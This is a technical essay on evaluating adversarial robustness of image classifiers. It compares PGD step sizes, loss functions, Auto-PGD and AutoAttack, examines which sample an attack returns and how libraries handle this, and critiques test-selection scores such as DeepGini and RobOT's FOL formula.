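With too few steps, PGD stops before it reaches a maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues measured 56.1% accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM samples, 50.0% on samples from seven PGD steps and 45.8% on samples from twenty. Seven steps of 2/255 are too few for a pixel to cross its whole allowed range, which may explain part of the difference. The extra steps also give the attack more chances to change direction.

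Retraining on samples from a short search also produces a less robust network. In the CIFAR-10 results of *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, networks trained on two-step PGD samples kept 42.97% accuracy against the AutoAttack set, compared with 46.95% for those trained with at least ten steps. At the largest of the four budgets tested, the figures were 3.77% and 11.48%.

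Even experienced evaluators reduce the number of steps to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used 40 steps instead of the default 100, and acknowledges that the attack inevitably misses some borderline samples as a result.

Adding steps stops helping fairly soon. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step length the loss levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and that very small steps did not give better final results. They warn against judging an attack by its number of iterations. In Durgule's experiments, the loss also levelled off before the twentieth step.

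A poor α can trap the search. In the two-coordinate example, the gradient at (0, 0.02) is (1.4, 1), so a search starting there with α = 0.05 moves to (0.05, 0.07). The gradient at that point is (−0.1, −0.5), which sends the search back to where it started. PGD would alternate between these two points, with gains of 0.02 and 0.065, for as long as it ran. With α = 0.02, it reaches (0.1, −0.1) in ten steps. Shorter steps require more iterations, however, so a suitable α depends on how many the tester can run.

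Momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next one, is a common remedy for such swings. In the version Croce and Hein use, each move is three quarters of the new sign step plus one quarter of the previous move, followed by projection. In the example above, this shrinks the swing in each coordinate from 0.05 to about 0.03 but does not end it.

Croce and Hein compared six fixed-step versions of PGD, with and without momentum, on 43 models. The version that most often did best used momentum and a step size of α = ε/4. With cross-entropy as the loss, the models' average accuracy against it was 54.84%. Their variant, Auto-PGD, which shortens its steps when progress stalls, lowered the average to 54.00%. It outperformed the best of the six versions on 32 of the 43 models. It did worse mainly on models with masked gradients, for which an extreme step size of 2ε worked best.

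### The choice of loss

Changing the loss made a bigger difference than changing the steps. When Croce and Hein replaced the cross-entropy loss in the best fixed-step version, average accuracy fell from 54.84% to about 50.4%.

The weakness of cross-entropy lies in the way its gradient depends on the model's confidence. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each label and then converts the scores to probabilities. If pᵢ is the probability of label i and vᵢ is the gradient of that label's score with respect to the input, the gradient of cross-entropy is

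$$\sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,v_i \;-\; (1-p_y)\,v_y$$

When the model gives the correct label y a probability close to 1, both 1 − p_y and every other pᵢ are close to 0, and the gradient almost vanishes. In exact arithmetic this would not matter, because PGD uses only the signs. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces the failures of cross-entropy to the resulting rounding and underflow.

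Suppose there are two labels and the correct one scores 20 higher. The wrong label has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the correct label's probability to exactly 1. The computed gradient then lacks the term that would lower the correct label's score, and its signs may be wrong. If the scores differ by 110, the wrong label's probability is too small to store, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD leaves the input unchanged.

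A model's accuracy under an iterated attack can be misleading. One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's evaluation had an accuracy of 81.30% on the original images and 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, so it looked almost immune. The same search with a different loss and a set of target labels reduced accuracy to 41.16%. Nearly every entry in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss had been zero. Dividing all the model's scores by a constant, which doesn't change any prediction, alone made ordinary PGD much more effective.

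The main alternatives use the scores directly. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one, so it is positive when the model misclassifies the sample. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides this margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 10, 6 and 2, with 10 belonging to the correct label, the CW loss is −4 and the DLR loss is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would change the CW loss to −400 but leave the DLR loss at −0.5. Croce and Hein found that the CW loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR on individual models and never more than 5 points better.

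Yu and colleagues keep cross-entropy but first rescale the scores so that the gap between the top two is fixed. An earlier version set the gap to 1 by trial, whereas they derive a value that minimises the numerical error. They report stronger attacks than with unscaled cross-entropy, CW or DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but they were testing their own method.

No loss function is best in every case. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, 40 steps left accuracy at 94.0% with the CW loss and 93.2% with cross-entropy. Croce and Hein found cross-entropy the most effective loss against defences that add randomness to the model.

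The loss also affects which failures the attack finds. *TsallisPGD* (2026) studies models that label each pixel of an image. With cross-entropy, the attack concentrates on pixels whose correct label already has a low probability, and it is less effective at changing pixels that the model labels confidently.

Targeted losses give more direct control over which wrong label the model outputs. Croce and Hein compared five random restarts of the untargeted DLR attack with nine runs that each aimed at a different wrong label. The targeted runs reduced accuracy further on 35 of 36 CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, by up to 12.5 points, though some of this gain came from using more computation. For coverage, a tester could keep one failing test case for each label reached, whereas random restarts leave the variety of labels to chance.

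### Masked gradients

Iteration does not solve gradient masking. If the gradient is uninformative throughout the area PGD visits, many steps may do no better than one. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts how many proposed defences turned out to rely on masking and failed against stronger attacks. Croce and Hein re-evaluated 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under the targeted DLR attack.

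Testers can check for such failures. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) runs PGD with 1 to 200 iterations and budgets from 2/255 to 64/255 to check whether robust accuracy changes as it should as the attack gets stronger. It also compares white-box attacks, which use the model's gradients, with black-box attacks, which use only its outputs. White-box attacks should find more failures. By this check, the MNIST results for Square Attack suggest that gradients are somewhat unreliable on those models as well.

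Running PGD with a very large budget is a simple way to check the search. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any image uniformly grey. A classifier can only guess at such an image, so if accuracy under PGD stays well above chance at that budget, the search has failed. A test suite generated by the same search would miss failures that exist.

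### Current comparisons of attack strength

Most papers compare attacks on different models with different amounts of computation. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks under common conditions. Each attack could use a total of at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 PGD steps. They scored each attack by comparing the smallest perturbations it found that made the model fail with the smallest found by any of the attacks. A score of 100 means that the attack matched the smallest known perturbation on every image.

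For perturbations limited by their largest change to any coordinate, the scores on five CIFAR-10 models were as follows:

| Attack | Score |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 97.6 |
| Auto-PGD | 97.5 |
| Basic iterative method | 94.6 |
| PDPGD, an attack that minimises the perturbation directly | 90.8 |
| FGSM | 62.9 |

Plain PGD ranked fourth, just below the basic iterative method. No attack that came first in a category uses a fixed step length, but the clear gap is between single-step and iterated attacks. With 1,000 steps available, the basic iterative method of 2016 was only three points behind the best attack, and on ImageNet it scored 98, against 99.2 for targeted Auto-PGD.

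This ranking measures the size of perturbations, so it is relevant to the worst-case meaning of "representative", though a method can find very small failing perturbations without finding the highest loss within a fixed budget. The ranking does not measure variety, so two attacks with the same score can return quite different samples.

Scores can vary more between implementations of the same attack than between the leading attacks. On ImageNet, Auto-PGD scored 97 in the AdvLib library but 39.1 in its original code. Cinà and colleagues observed that the original code used the cross-entropy loss while AdvLib used the DLR loss. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited by the sum of all changes, Auto-PGD scored 90.9 in the original code but about 26 in the ART library. ART made five random starts instead of one, and the extra starts used up the allowance before the attack could try smaller budgets.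 In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues again place Auto-PGD in the small group of consistently strong attacks, and urge practitioners to audit an implementation before relying on it.

Recent evaluations often use plain PGD for routine measurements and a stronger set of attacks for the final figure. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) uses PGD to monitor robustness during training, then evaluates the finished models with Auto-PGD and AutoAttack. *PRBench* (2025) reports ten-step and twenty-step PGD alongside a CW attack and AutoAttack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) relies on AutoAttack and the RobustBench benchmark.

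Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack in 2020 from four attacks: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, Square Attack, and FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that makes the model fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and varied attacks. Some evaluators use only part of the set. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, for example, omits FAB because it is much less effective on the models tested there. In 2020, however, FAB found more failures than the other three attacks on several models with signs of gradient masking, so leaving it out is safest when the gradients have passed the checks above.

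AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as a failure as soon as one of them succeeds. Croce and Hein note that combining attacks helps because attacks with similar overall results may succeed on different images. When several attacks succeed on the same image, the score does not show whether they found the same failure. Yu and colleagues object that such combinations take a lot of computation and still overestimate the robustness of some advanced defences.

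## Which sample of the path is kept

Wang and colleagues base their complaint about PGD on the claim that it does not select among the samples it passes through. This is true of the textbook algorithm, which runs the model on each sample only to obtain the gradient. It takes the next step whether or not the previous one raised the loss, and after N steps it returns the last sample.

The update formula computes each sample from the previous one but does not determine which sample is returned. Any sample on the path could be the output, and implementations of PGD use different return rules to choose one.

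### Return rules

Instead of the last sample, a method can return:

- The sample with the highest loss. This suits a search for the worst case near a seed.
- The first failing sample. The run can stop there, which saves computation when the tester only wants to know whether the model can fail.
- The failing sample with the smallest change from the seed. This shows how large a perturbation the model withstands.
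- Every failing sample. This fills a test pool quickly and leaves the choice to a later selection rule. RobOT works this way, as Wang and colleagues describe it.

All four rules take little extra compute. PGD has to run the model on a sample to get the gradient there, so it already has the prediction and the loss for every sample except the last, which needs one more forward pass.

The highest-loss rule can discard a failure when the loss is cross-entropy. Suppose a model with three labels gives the correct one a probability of 0.40 at one sample, and the other two 0.35 and 0.25. The prediction is correct and the loss is about 0.92. At another sample, the correct label has probability 0.45 and the others 0.50 and 0.05. The model errs, but the loss is only about 0.80, so the rule keeps the first sample. The CW loss avoids this problem because it is positive exactly when the model errs. The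 general template for gradient attacks in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) avoids it by restricting the choice to samples that fool the model and returning the one with the best loss.

### An example in one coordinate

Let d be the change to a single coordinate, with a budget of 0.1, and suppose the loss exceeds its value at the seed by

$$40d - 400d^2$$

This gain is 0 at the seed and peaks at 1 when d = 0.05. Suppose also that the model errs only when the gain exceeds 0.91, that is, when d is between 0.035 and 0.065.

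PGD starts at 0 with α = 0.04. The gradient, 40 − 800d, is positive there, so the first step moves to 0.04, where the gain is 0.96 and the model errs. The gradient is still positive, so the second step moves past the peak to 0.08, where the gain is 0.64 and the model is correct. The gradient is now negative, so the third step returns to 0.04, and the search keeps alternating between these two points. After ten steps it is at 0.08, so it returns a sample that the model classifies correctly, although the model misclassified five of the ten iterates. A run of nine steps would have returned a misclassified sample.

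The return rules give the following results for ten steps of this length and for ten shorter ones:

| Return rule | Output with α = 0.04 | Output with α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Last sample | 0.08, correct | 0.05, failing |
| Highest loss | 0.04, failing | 0.05, failing |
| First failure | 0.04, failing | 0.04, failing |
| Smallest failing change | 0.04, failing | 0.04, failing |
| Every failure | 0.04, five times | 0.04 once, 0.05 six times |

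With the long step, keeping every failure gives five copies of one point, so selection recovers the failure but adds no variety. With the short step, the last sample is already at the peak, so the highest-loss rule picks the same sample. The harm from returning the last sample therefore depends on how well the step length suits the loss.

The problem remains with a random start. If the run with α = 0.04 starts at a uniformly random point within the budget, it passes through a failing sample 75% of the time but ends on one only 32.5% of the time. Returning a failing sample whenever the run passes through one would more than double the number of failing test cases. The other 25% of runs would still produce none, because their steps jump over the failing range every time.

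A record of the best sample can also improve the search. Suppose PGD returns to 0.04, its best point so far, and halves the step to 0.02. It then alternates between 0.04 and 0.06, which both fail with a gain of 0.96. If it goes back to 0.04 and halves the step again, the next move reaches the peak at 0.05. The tester now has three failing samples, though all are in the same failing range.

### Auto-PGD

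Croce and Hein built this idea into Auto-PGD. The attack records the sample with the highest loss so far, returns it at the end and also uses it to steer the search. It starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed region. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The attack did not shorten the step at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss has not improved since then.

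The alternation in the example meets the first condition because only every second step raises the loss. The second condition covers longer cycles, in which the loss rises for several steps, drops, and rises again without exceeding its earlier maximum.

After each halving, the search restarts from the recorded sample. Croce and Hein reason that short steps explore only a small area, so the search should explore around the best candidate. The tester sets only the number of steps. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of them, and the intervals then shrink by three percentage points each time, down to a minimum of 6%. A run of 100 steps therefore has checkpoints after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If the attack halves the step size at every checkpoint, it ends with a step of ε/128.

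Croce and Hein's comparison of Auto-PGD with PGD helps to separate the benefit of keeping the best sample from the benefit of Auto-PGD's search, because they let both methods keep their best results. They plotted the best loss each method had found so far, and counted an image as robust only if the attack had found no sample that the model misclassified. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step lengths between ε/100 and 2ε, on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. Auto-PGD, given 25 to 1,000 steps, reached a higher average loss in every case and nearly always a lower robust accuracy. Keeping the best sample therefore does not explain all of Auto-PGD's advantage on these models, and the rest comes from its adaptive search.

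The same plots show that Auto-PGD's intermediate samples depend on the planned number of iterations. When more iterations are planned, the loss rises more slowly at first and ends higher, because the attack explores with large steps for longer. A tester who interrupts a long run early may get weaker samples than a short run would have produced.

The published Auto-PGD algorithm keeps a single sample from the path and replaces it whenever it finds one with a higher loss. With cross-entropy, the model may classify the kept sample correctly, as in the three-label example. At least one implementation therefore stores the best misclassified sample separately from the sample with the highest loss.

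### Early stopping and the smallest failing change

Attack libraries have long offered the option of returning the first failing sample. *Gradient-based attacks*, the documentation for an early version of the widely used Python library Foolbox, lists an option that ends a PGD run as soon as it finds one. In the one-coordinate example, the run would end after the first of its ten steps. Some training methods deliberately use samples from runs stopped early.

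The same version of Foolbox could also search for the smallest budget ε at which PGD succeeds. It ran PGD up to 20 times by default and kept the step length in a fixed ratio to ε. If the step in the example is half the budget, a bisection that starts at 0.05 tries budgets of 0.05, 0.025, 0.0375, 0.0313, 0.0344 and 0.0359. The first, third and sixth runs fool the model, so after six runs the tester knows that a change of 0.036 is enough, which is slightly above the true limit of 0.035.

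A poor return rule can mislead such a search. If it starts with a budget of 0.08, the step is 0.04 and PGD alternates as before. If a ten-step run checks only its last sample, the prediction for that sample is correct, so the bisection moves to larger budgets, although less than half the budget would have been enough to cause an error. Checking every sample avoids this mistake.

Other attacks minimise the change directly. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the earliest of them, by Szegedy and colleagues. It looks for an image x′ that minimises

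$$c\,\lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + L_{\text{target}}(x')$$

where the first term is the squared straight-line distance from the seed x, and the second is low when the model gives x′ the target label. The constant c sets the balance between the two. A large c keeps the image close to the seed but may leave the label unchanged, so the attack solves the problem for several values of c and looks for the one that gives the closest failing sample. Selection among candidates has thus been part of adversarial testing from the start. Carlini and Wagner point out that FGSM serves a different purpose, since its designers wanted speed and not minimal changes.

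Carlini and Wagner also select among target labels. For their "best case", they attack a seed once for every wrong label and report the label that was easiest to reach. They consider an untargeted attack a faster but often less accurate substitute.

At each step, DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2016) approximates the model as linear and moves the sample to the nearest point where that approximation predicts a change of label. It then checks the real model and repeats until the label changes, so it returns its first failing sample. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) varies the size of the allowed region around the seed, starting from zero. It shrinks the region when the current sample fails and widens it when the sample does not, so the path keeps crossing the boundary between correct and wrong predictions. FMN returns the failing sample it found closest to the seed.

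These attacks measure how close the nearest failure is, but the samples they return can be poor representatives in other ways. A sample with the smallest failing change lies at the edge of the failing range. In the example, only about 59% of the points within 0.005 of d = 0.0359 also fail, while every point within 0.005 of the peak fails. The peak is therefore the better choice if "representative" is meant in the local sense.

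Samples from the edge also tend to lose their effect on a different model. One defence compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it, and its designers tested it with DeepFool samples made on the network without compression. When Pintor and colleagues repeated the test, the defended model's accuracy stayed at or above 74%. They reduced it to about 1% by running PGD until the model misclassified the images with high confidence, though part of the drop came from also including an approximation of the compression in the gradient.

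### Failures found and then lost

Pintor and colleagues studied attacks that find an adversarial sample midway but return one that is not adversarial. They call this a "silent success" and treat it as an implementation error, not as a property of PGD. Their indicator is 1 for a seed if this happens and 0 otherwise.

They applied it to 100 seeds per model, mostly by repeating attacks that other researchers had used in published evaluations:

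| Model | Accuracy on the returned samples | Seeds with a silent success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image classifier | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained image classifier | 48% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all, an image classifier | 67% | 23% |
| Random input transformations, an image classifier | 32% | 33% |
| MalConv, a detector of Windows malware | 26% | 12% |

Judging from the figures for k-winners-take-all, checking every iterate would have lowered robust accuracy from 67% to 44% without computing any extra gradients. Pintor and colleagues reduced it to 9%, but they also ran more steps and averaged the loss over 2,000 noisy copies of the input. Changing the return rule alone thus accounts for about 23 of the 58 percentage points. For MalConv, the same calculation gives a drop from 26% to 14%. The MalConv attack changes the structure of a program file without affecting what the program does,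 so the problem also occurs outside images.

The figures for the random transformations do not add up in the same way: there are 33 silent successes, but only 32 seeds survived the attack. This is probably because the defence transforms its input at random for each prediction, so a sample that fails in one pass may succeed in the next. For such a model, a single recorded failure is weak evidence, and a tester should run the sample several times before adding it to a suite.

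Of the 68 silent successes, 56 occurred on the two image classifiers whose loss is very uneven. One is a k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, so its result can jump between two nearly identical inputs. The other uses random transformations. Pintor and colleagues measured the relative change in loss at random points within a distance of 0.001 of a sample. The average was 41% for the k-winners-take-all network and at least 100%, the measure's cap, for the classifier with random transformations, compared with 2% for the ordinary classifier and 0.06% for the adversarially trained one. On these two smoother models, PGD lost no failures, even though it took 100 steps of 0.03, each almost as large as the whole budget of 8/255. It also lost none on a linear detector of Android malware, whose gradient is the same everywhere, so the loss never falls along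 the path. MalConv is an exception, because the attack lost failures on 12% of the seeds although Pintor and colleagues detected no such instability in its loss.

For the image classifiers, the pattern limits what testers can gain by keeping intermediate samples. They recover the most failures where the model's output varies sharply over tiny distances, but a failing sample there may have many neighbours that do not fail, which would make it a poor representative of them. This is an inference, because Pintor and colleagues measured changes in the loss, not the label.

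Pintor and colleagues propose fixing this with a wrapper around the attack that tracks and returns the best sample. They also use this record to test for convergence, by comparing the best loss at the end of a run with the best loss ten steps earlier. If the improvement over those ten steps is at least 1% of the total improvement, they conclude that the attack stopped too soon. In the one-coordinate example, a run of 100 steps would pass this test because its best gain stays at 0.96 from the first step on, although the peak is 1 and the returned sample does not fail. The indicator for silent successes would catch this error, so it is worth using both checks.

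Written advice has not been enough to prevent such mistakes. In 2019, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which gives guidelines for testing defences. Croce and Hein call it seminal but found that even papers that tried to follow it could overstate robustness. Pintor and colleagues cite 13 later defences whose designers also overestimated their robustness, and attribute this to the difficulty of applying the advice without automatic checks.

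Even a selective attack can return the wrong sample for some purposes. When AutoAttack finds no failure, it returns the original seed. This does not affect a count of failures on the model under attack, but it matters if the tester then tries the samples on another model, because a heavily perturbed sample that narrowly failed to fool the first model might fool the second. Pintor and colleagues report that this has led to flawed evaluations. Testing-retraining pipelines face the same risk when they measure a retrained model on samples made against the original one, which is how Wang and colleagues describe RobOT's validation set. An unperturbed seed in such a set would make the retrained model look more robust than it is.

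A record of the path also doesn't help if the path never reaches a failure, because no return rule can then select one. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD against six published robust models, with ten seeds each and no limit on the perturbation, so failures certainly existed. On five of the models, the attack still found none for two to five of the seeds, and on the sixth it found none for any seed.

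### What current libraries return

Most testers use PGD from a library, so whether the criticism applies to their work depends on which sample the library returns by default. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD returned the last sample in four popular Python libraries: CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and torchattacks. The current torchattacks documentation still shows this behaviour. Its PGD code takes ten steps by default and computes the loss at the starting point and after each of the first nine steps. It then takes the tenth step and returns the result without computing its loss.

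Other libraries, including robustness (from Mądry's laboratory), rai_toolbox (MIT Lincoln Laboratory) and ares (Tsinghua University), keep the best sample unless the user asks for the last one. In the robustness library, the best sample is the one with the highest loss, and an option for random restarts keeps the highest-loss result for each input.

| Library | Sample that PGD returns by default |
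|---|---|
| torchattacks, current documentation | Last |
| CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0 and Foolbox 3.3.3, as checked by Pintor and colleagues | Last |
| robustness | Highest loss |
| rai_toolbox | Best |
| ares | Best |

The three versions in the second row date from around 2022, and later releases may differ. A tester can find out which sample any library keeps by running ten steps on a toy model like the one-coordinate example and checking whether the result is 0.04 or 0.08.

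Some toolkits run attacks through another library, which makes it harder to see which sample is kept. SecML-Torch offers several implementations of PGD through one interface, and its *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.pgd* uses Foolbox's version by default. The toolkit has trackers that record an attack step by step, but they work only with its own implementation, which the user has to choose. Its tutorial *Restarts and Ensembles* shows how to combine several PGD runs and count a seed as a failure if any of them succeeds. This selects among the end points of the runs, so a failing sample in the middle of a run would still go unnoticed if the run returned only its last sample.

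Users of torchattacks can also switch to a selective attack, Auto-PGD, within the library. It runs for ten steps by default, whereas Croce and Hein use 100 in AutoAttack. In a ten-step run, their schedule would put the first checkpoint after the third step. That leaves few steps for exploration, so a tester who switches should also raise the number of steps.

### How far the charge holds

The criticism is correct for textbook PGD and for the default PGD in torchattacks. It is also correct for much published work, if Pintor and colleagues are right that many evaluations relied on the four libraries they examined. It was never true of every implementation, and it is wrong about Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein published four years before Wang and colleagues' paper. Recent evaluations commonly use Auto-PGD for their final figures.

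If the loss is smooth and the steps suit it, the last sample is usually close to the best one, and the counts for the two smooth image classifiers suggest that testers lose few or no failures. Testers should keep a record if the loss is uneven or nobody has tuned the step length. The MalConv result is a reason to keep one on other models too, since that attack lost failures without any sign of an unstable loss.

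A path may cross several regions with different wrong labels. For example, the model might label a stop sign "yield" after four steps and "speed limit" after nine. The highest-loss rule keeps only one of these failures, so testers who want variety could instead use the same record to keep the best sample for each wrong label. This would improve coverage only when paths cross more than one such region.

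The return rules above compare samples by their loss, their order on the path or their distance from the seed. None of these measures how representative a sample is in the local sense, which is the sense Wang and colleagues use. To judge how well a sample represents its surroundings, a tester has to examine nearby points off the path.

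## Scores for choosing among failing samples

A tester who keeps every failing sample, as RobOT does, soon has more test cases than a suite can hold and needs a way to rank them. Wang, Wei and colleagues compare three ranking scores. The Gini score uses the model's output probabilities for a test case, the first-order loss (FOL) uses the gradient at that test case, and contextual confidence uses the model's output probabilities for close neighbours.

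### The Gini score

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, designed their score for testers who have many unlabelled inputs and can afford to label only some of them. If the model gives the N labels probabilities p₁ to p_N for an input t, the score is

$$\xi(t) = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^2$$

This score is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the model's output distribution differ. It is 0.5 for the output (0.5, 0.5) and 0.18 for (0.9, 0.1). For N labels, the maximum is 1 − 1/N, which occurs when all labels are equally probable. Feng and colleagues note that entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory, is almost equivalent, but they prefer a sum of squares because it is simpler to compute.

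DeepGini gives an input a higher score when the model assigns similar probabilities to several labels, on the reasoning that the model is then more likely to be wrong. Three-label outputs of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) score 0.64, 0.62, 0.54 and 0.34, so the tester would label them in that order. Orderings were graded from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for one that puts every misclassified input first. On 10,000 MNIST images, DeepGini reached 0.984, compared with at most 0.658 for orderings based on neuron coverage. With 39,705 adversarial images added, it reached 0.991.

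Those results are about separating failures from correct predictions, which is easy for gradient-sign test cases because the tester knows their correct labels. Wang, Wei and colleagues object that DeepGini's hypothesis does not apply when every candidate fails.

The score still puts failing test cases in an order, but often the wrong one for a search for the worst case. With two labels, let p be the probability of the correct label, which is below 0.5 when the test case fails. The Gini score is then 2p(1 − p), which falls as p falls, while the loss, −ln p, rises. Ranking failures from the highest Gini score down is therefore the same as ranking them from the lowest loss up. With three labels the connection is looser:

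| Correct label | First wrong label | Second wrong label | Loss | Gini score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.545 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.039 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 4.61 | 0.510 |

The last test case has both a high loss and a high score because the model splits most of its probability between two wrong labels. Wang, Chen and colleagues plotted the losses of selected test cases and found that DeepGini often selected those with lower losses. A "hard" adversarial example, which the model assigns to the wrong label with 99.99% confidence, scores about 0.0002 and is ranked at the end of the list.

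Feng and colleagues also draw on active learning to justify using the score for retraining. Active learning selects for labeling the inputs that the model is least certain about, which lie near the boundary between two predictions. A high Gini score identifies such inputs. But active learning is meant to reduce the amount of labeling, and gradient-sign test cases need no new labeling, so samples near the boundary are not necessarily the best choice here.

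### The first-order stationary condition

The simplest alternative is to rank test cases by their loss, which Wang, Chen and colleagues call the zero-order loss. They accept this for test cases from the same seed, but consider it less suitable across seeds. High losses are easier to reach around seeds on which the model generalises badly, so test cases from those seeds could fill the suite. They wanted a score that shows how close a test case is to the highest loss around its own seed.

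They took one from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, who had devised the first-order stationary condition (FOSC) to check how well an attack had maximised the loss. Let x₀ be the seed, xᵗ the test case, g the gradient of the loss at xᵗ, and X the allowed region around the seed. The score is

$$c(x^t) = \max_{x \in X} \langle x - x^t,\, g\rangle$$

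The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. The score is the largest further gain that a linear approximation at xᵗ predicts in the allowed region. A lower score is better, and zero means the approximation predicts no further gain. Wang, Ma and colleagues adapted the score from the Frank–Wolfe gap, a measure of convergence in constrained optimisation.

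To find a formula, write x − xᵗ as (x − x₀) − (xᵗ − x₀). Only the first part depends on x, and maximising it is the problem that FGSM solves, with the answer ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. For a budget on each coordinate,

$$c(x^t) = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| - \langle x^t - x_0,\, g\rangle$$

If δᵢ is the change to coordinate i, that coordinate contributes ε|gᵢ| − δᵢgᵢ. This is never negative, and it is zero only if gᵢ is zero or the coordinate has moved by the full ε in the direction of the gradient.

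For an FGSM sample without clipping, each coordinate contributes 0 if its gradient entry has the same sign at the sample as at the seed, and 2ε|gᵢ| if the sign has flipped. The score therefore measures how much error the curvature of the loss has introduced into the single step. For PGD, the score takes almost no extra computation because it reuses the gradients from the attack.

Wang, Ma and colleagues reject gradient length as a criterion for constrained problems. The gradient can still be long at a maximum on the edge of the allowed region, because the loss would keep rising if the budget were larger. The subtracted inner product corrects for this.

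They tested the score on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ten-step PGD samples, divided into 20 groups with scores from 0 to 0.1. Accuracy fell and loss rose roughly linearly as the score approached zero. They also followed 20 individual samples, whose scores all fell towards zero while their losses levelled off at widely different values. RobOT's designers wanted this property for comparisons across seeds.

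Wang, Ma and colleagues also used the score to decide when to stop PGD during training. Their method stops perturbing an image once the image's score is below a threshold, which falls to zero as training proceeds. This version of PGD does discriminate between intermediate samples, and it was published five years before Wang, Wei and colleagues criticized PGD for not doing so.

### RobOT's formula

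Wang, Chen and colleagues quote the formula for a budget on each coordinate correctly. They then derive another, because many testing tools limit the straight-line length of the perturbation instead. Their result is

$$\text{FOL}(x^t) = \varepsilon\,\lVert g \rVert_2$$

which is ε times the Euclidean length of the gradient. The derivation contains an error. It starts from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the inner product of x − xᵗ and g is at most the product of their lengths. It then replaces the length of x − xᵗ by ε. But the allowed region limits the distance of x from the seed, not from the test case, and two points in the region can be up to 2ε apart. Splitting x − xᵗ as before gives the exact value:

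$$c(x^t) = \varepsilon\,\lVert g \rVert_2 - \langle x^t - x_0,\, g\rangle$$

RobOT's formula agrees with this only if the test case is the seed or its displacement is at right angles to the gradient.

Suppose the seed is at (0, 0), the budget is 1 and the loss has gradient (3, 4) everywhere. The gradient has length 5, and the loss is highest at (0.6, 0.8), one unit from the seed in the gradient's direction. The inner product of that step and the gradient is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, so the exact score is 5 − 5 = 0. At (−0.6, −0.8), where the loss is lowest, the exact score is 10. RobOT's formula gives 5 at both points and at the seed. It gives every test case the same score when the loss is linear, so it cannot rank them.

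It can rank them in the wrong order when the loss is curved. The table below uses the earlier two-coordinate example, with the gain 2a + b − 30ab and ε = 0.1. The exact scores use the formula for a budget on each coordinate.

| Sample (a, b) | Gain | Exact score | RobOT's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed (0, 0) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| FGSM sample (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| PGD, step 1 (0.05, 0.05) | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
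| PGD, step 2 (0.1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| PGD, step 3 (0.1, −0.05) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| PGD, step 4: global maximum (0.1, −0.1) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Lower maximum (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Saddle point (0.033, 0.067) | 0.067 | 0 | 0 |

RobOT's formula gives the worst case the poorest score because the gradient gets longer towards the corner where that case lies. Test cases from FGSM and PGD need the formula for a per-coordinate budget, so a tester can use the correct version that the RobOT paper quotes.

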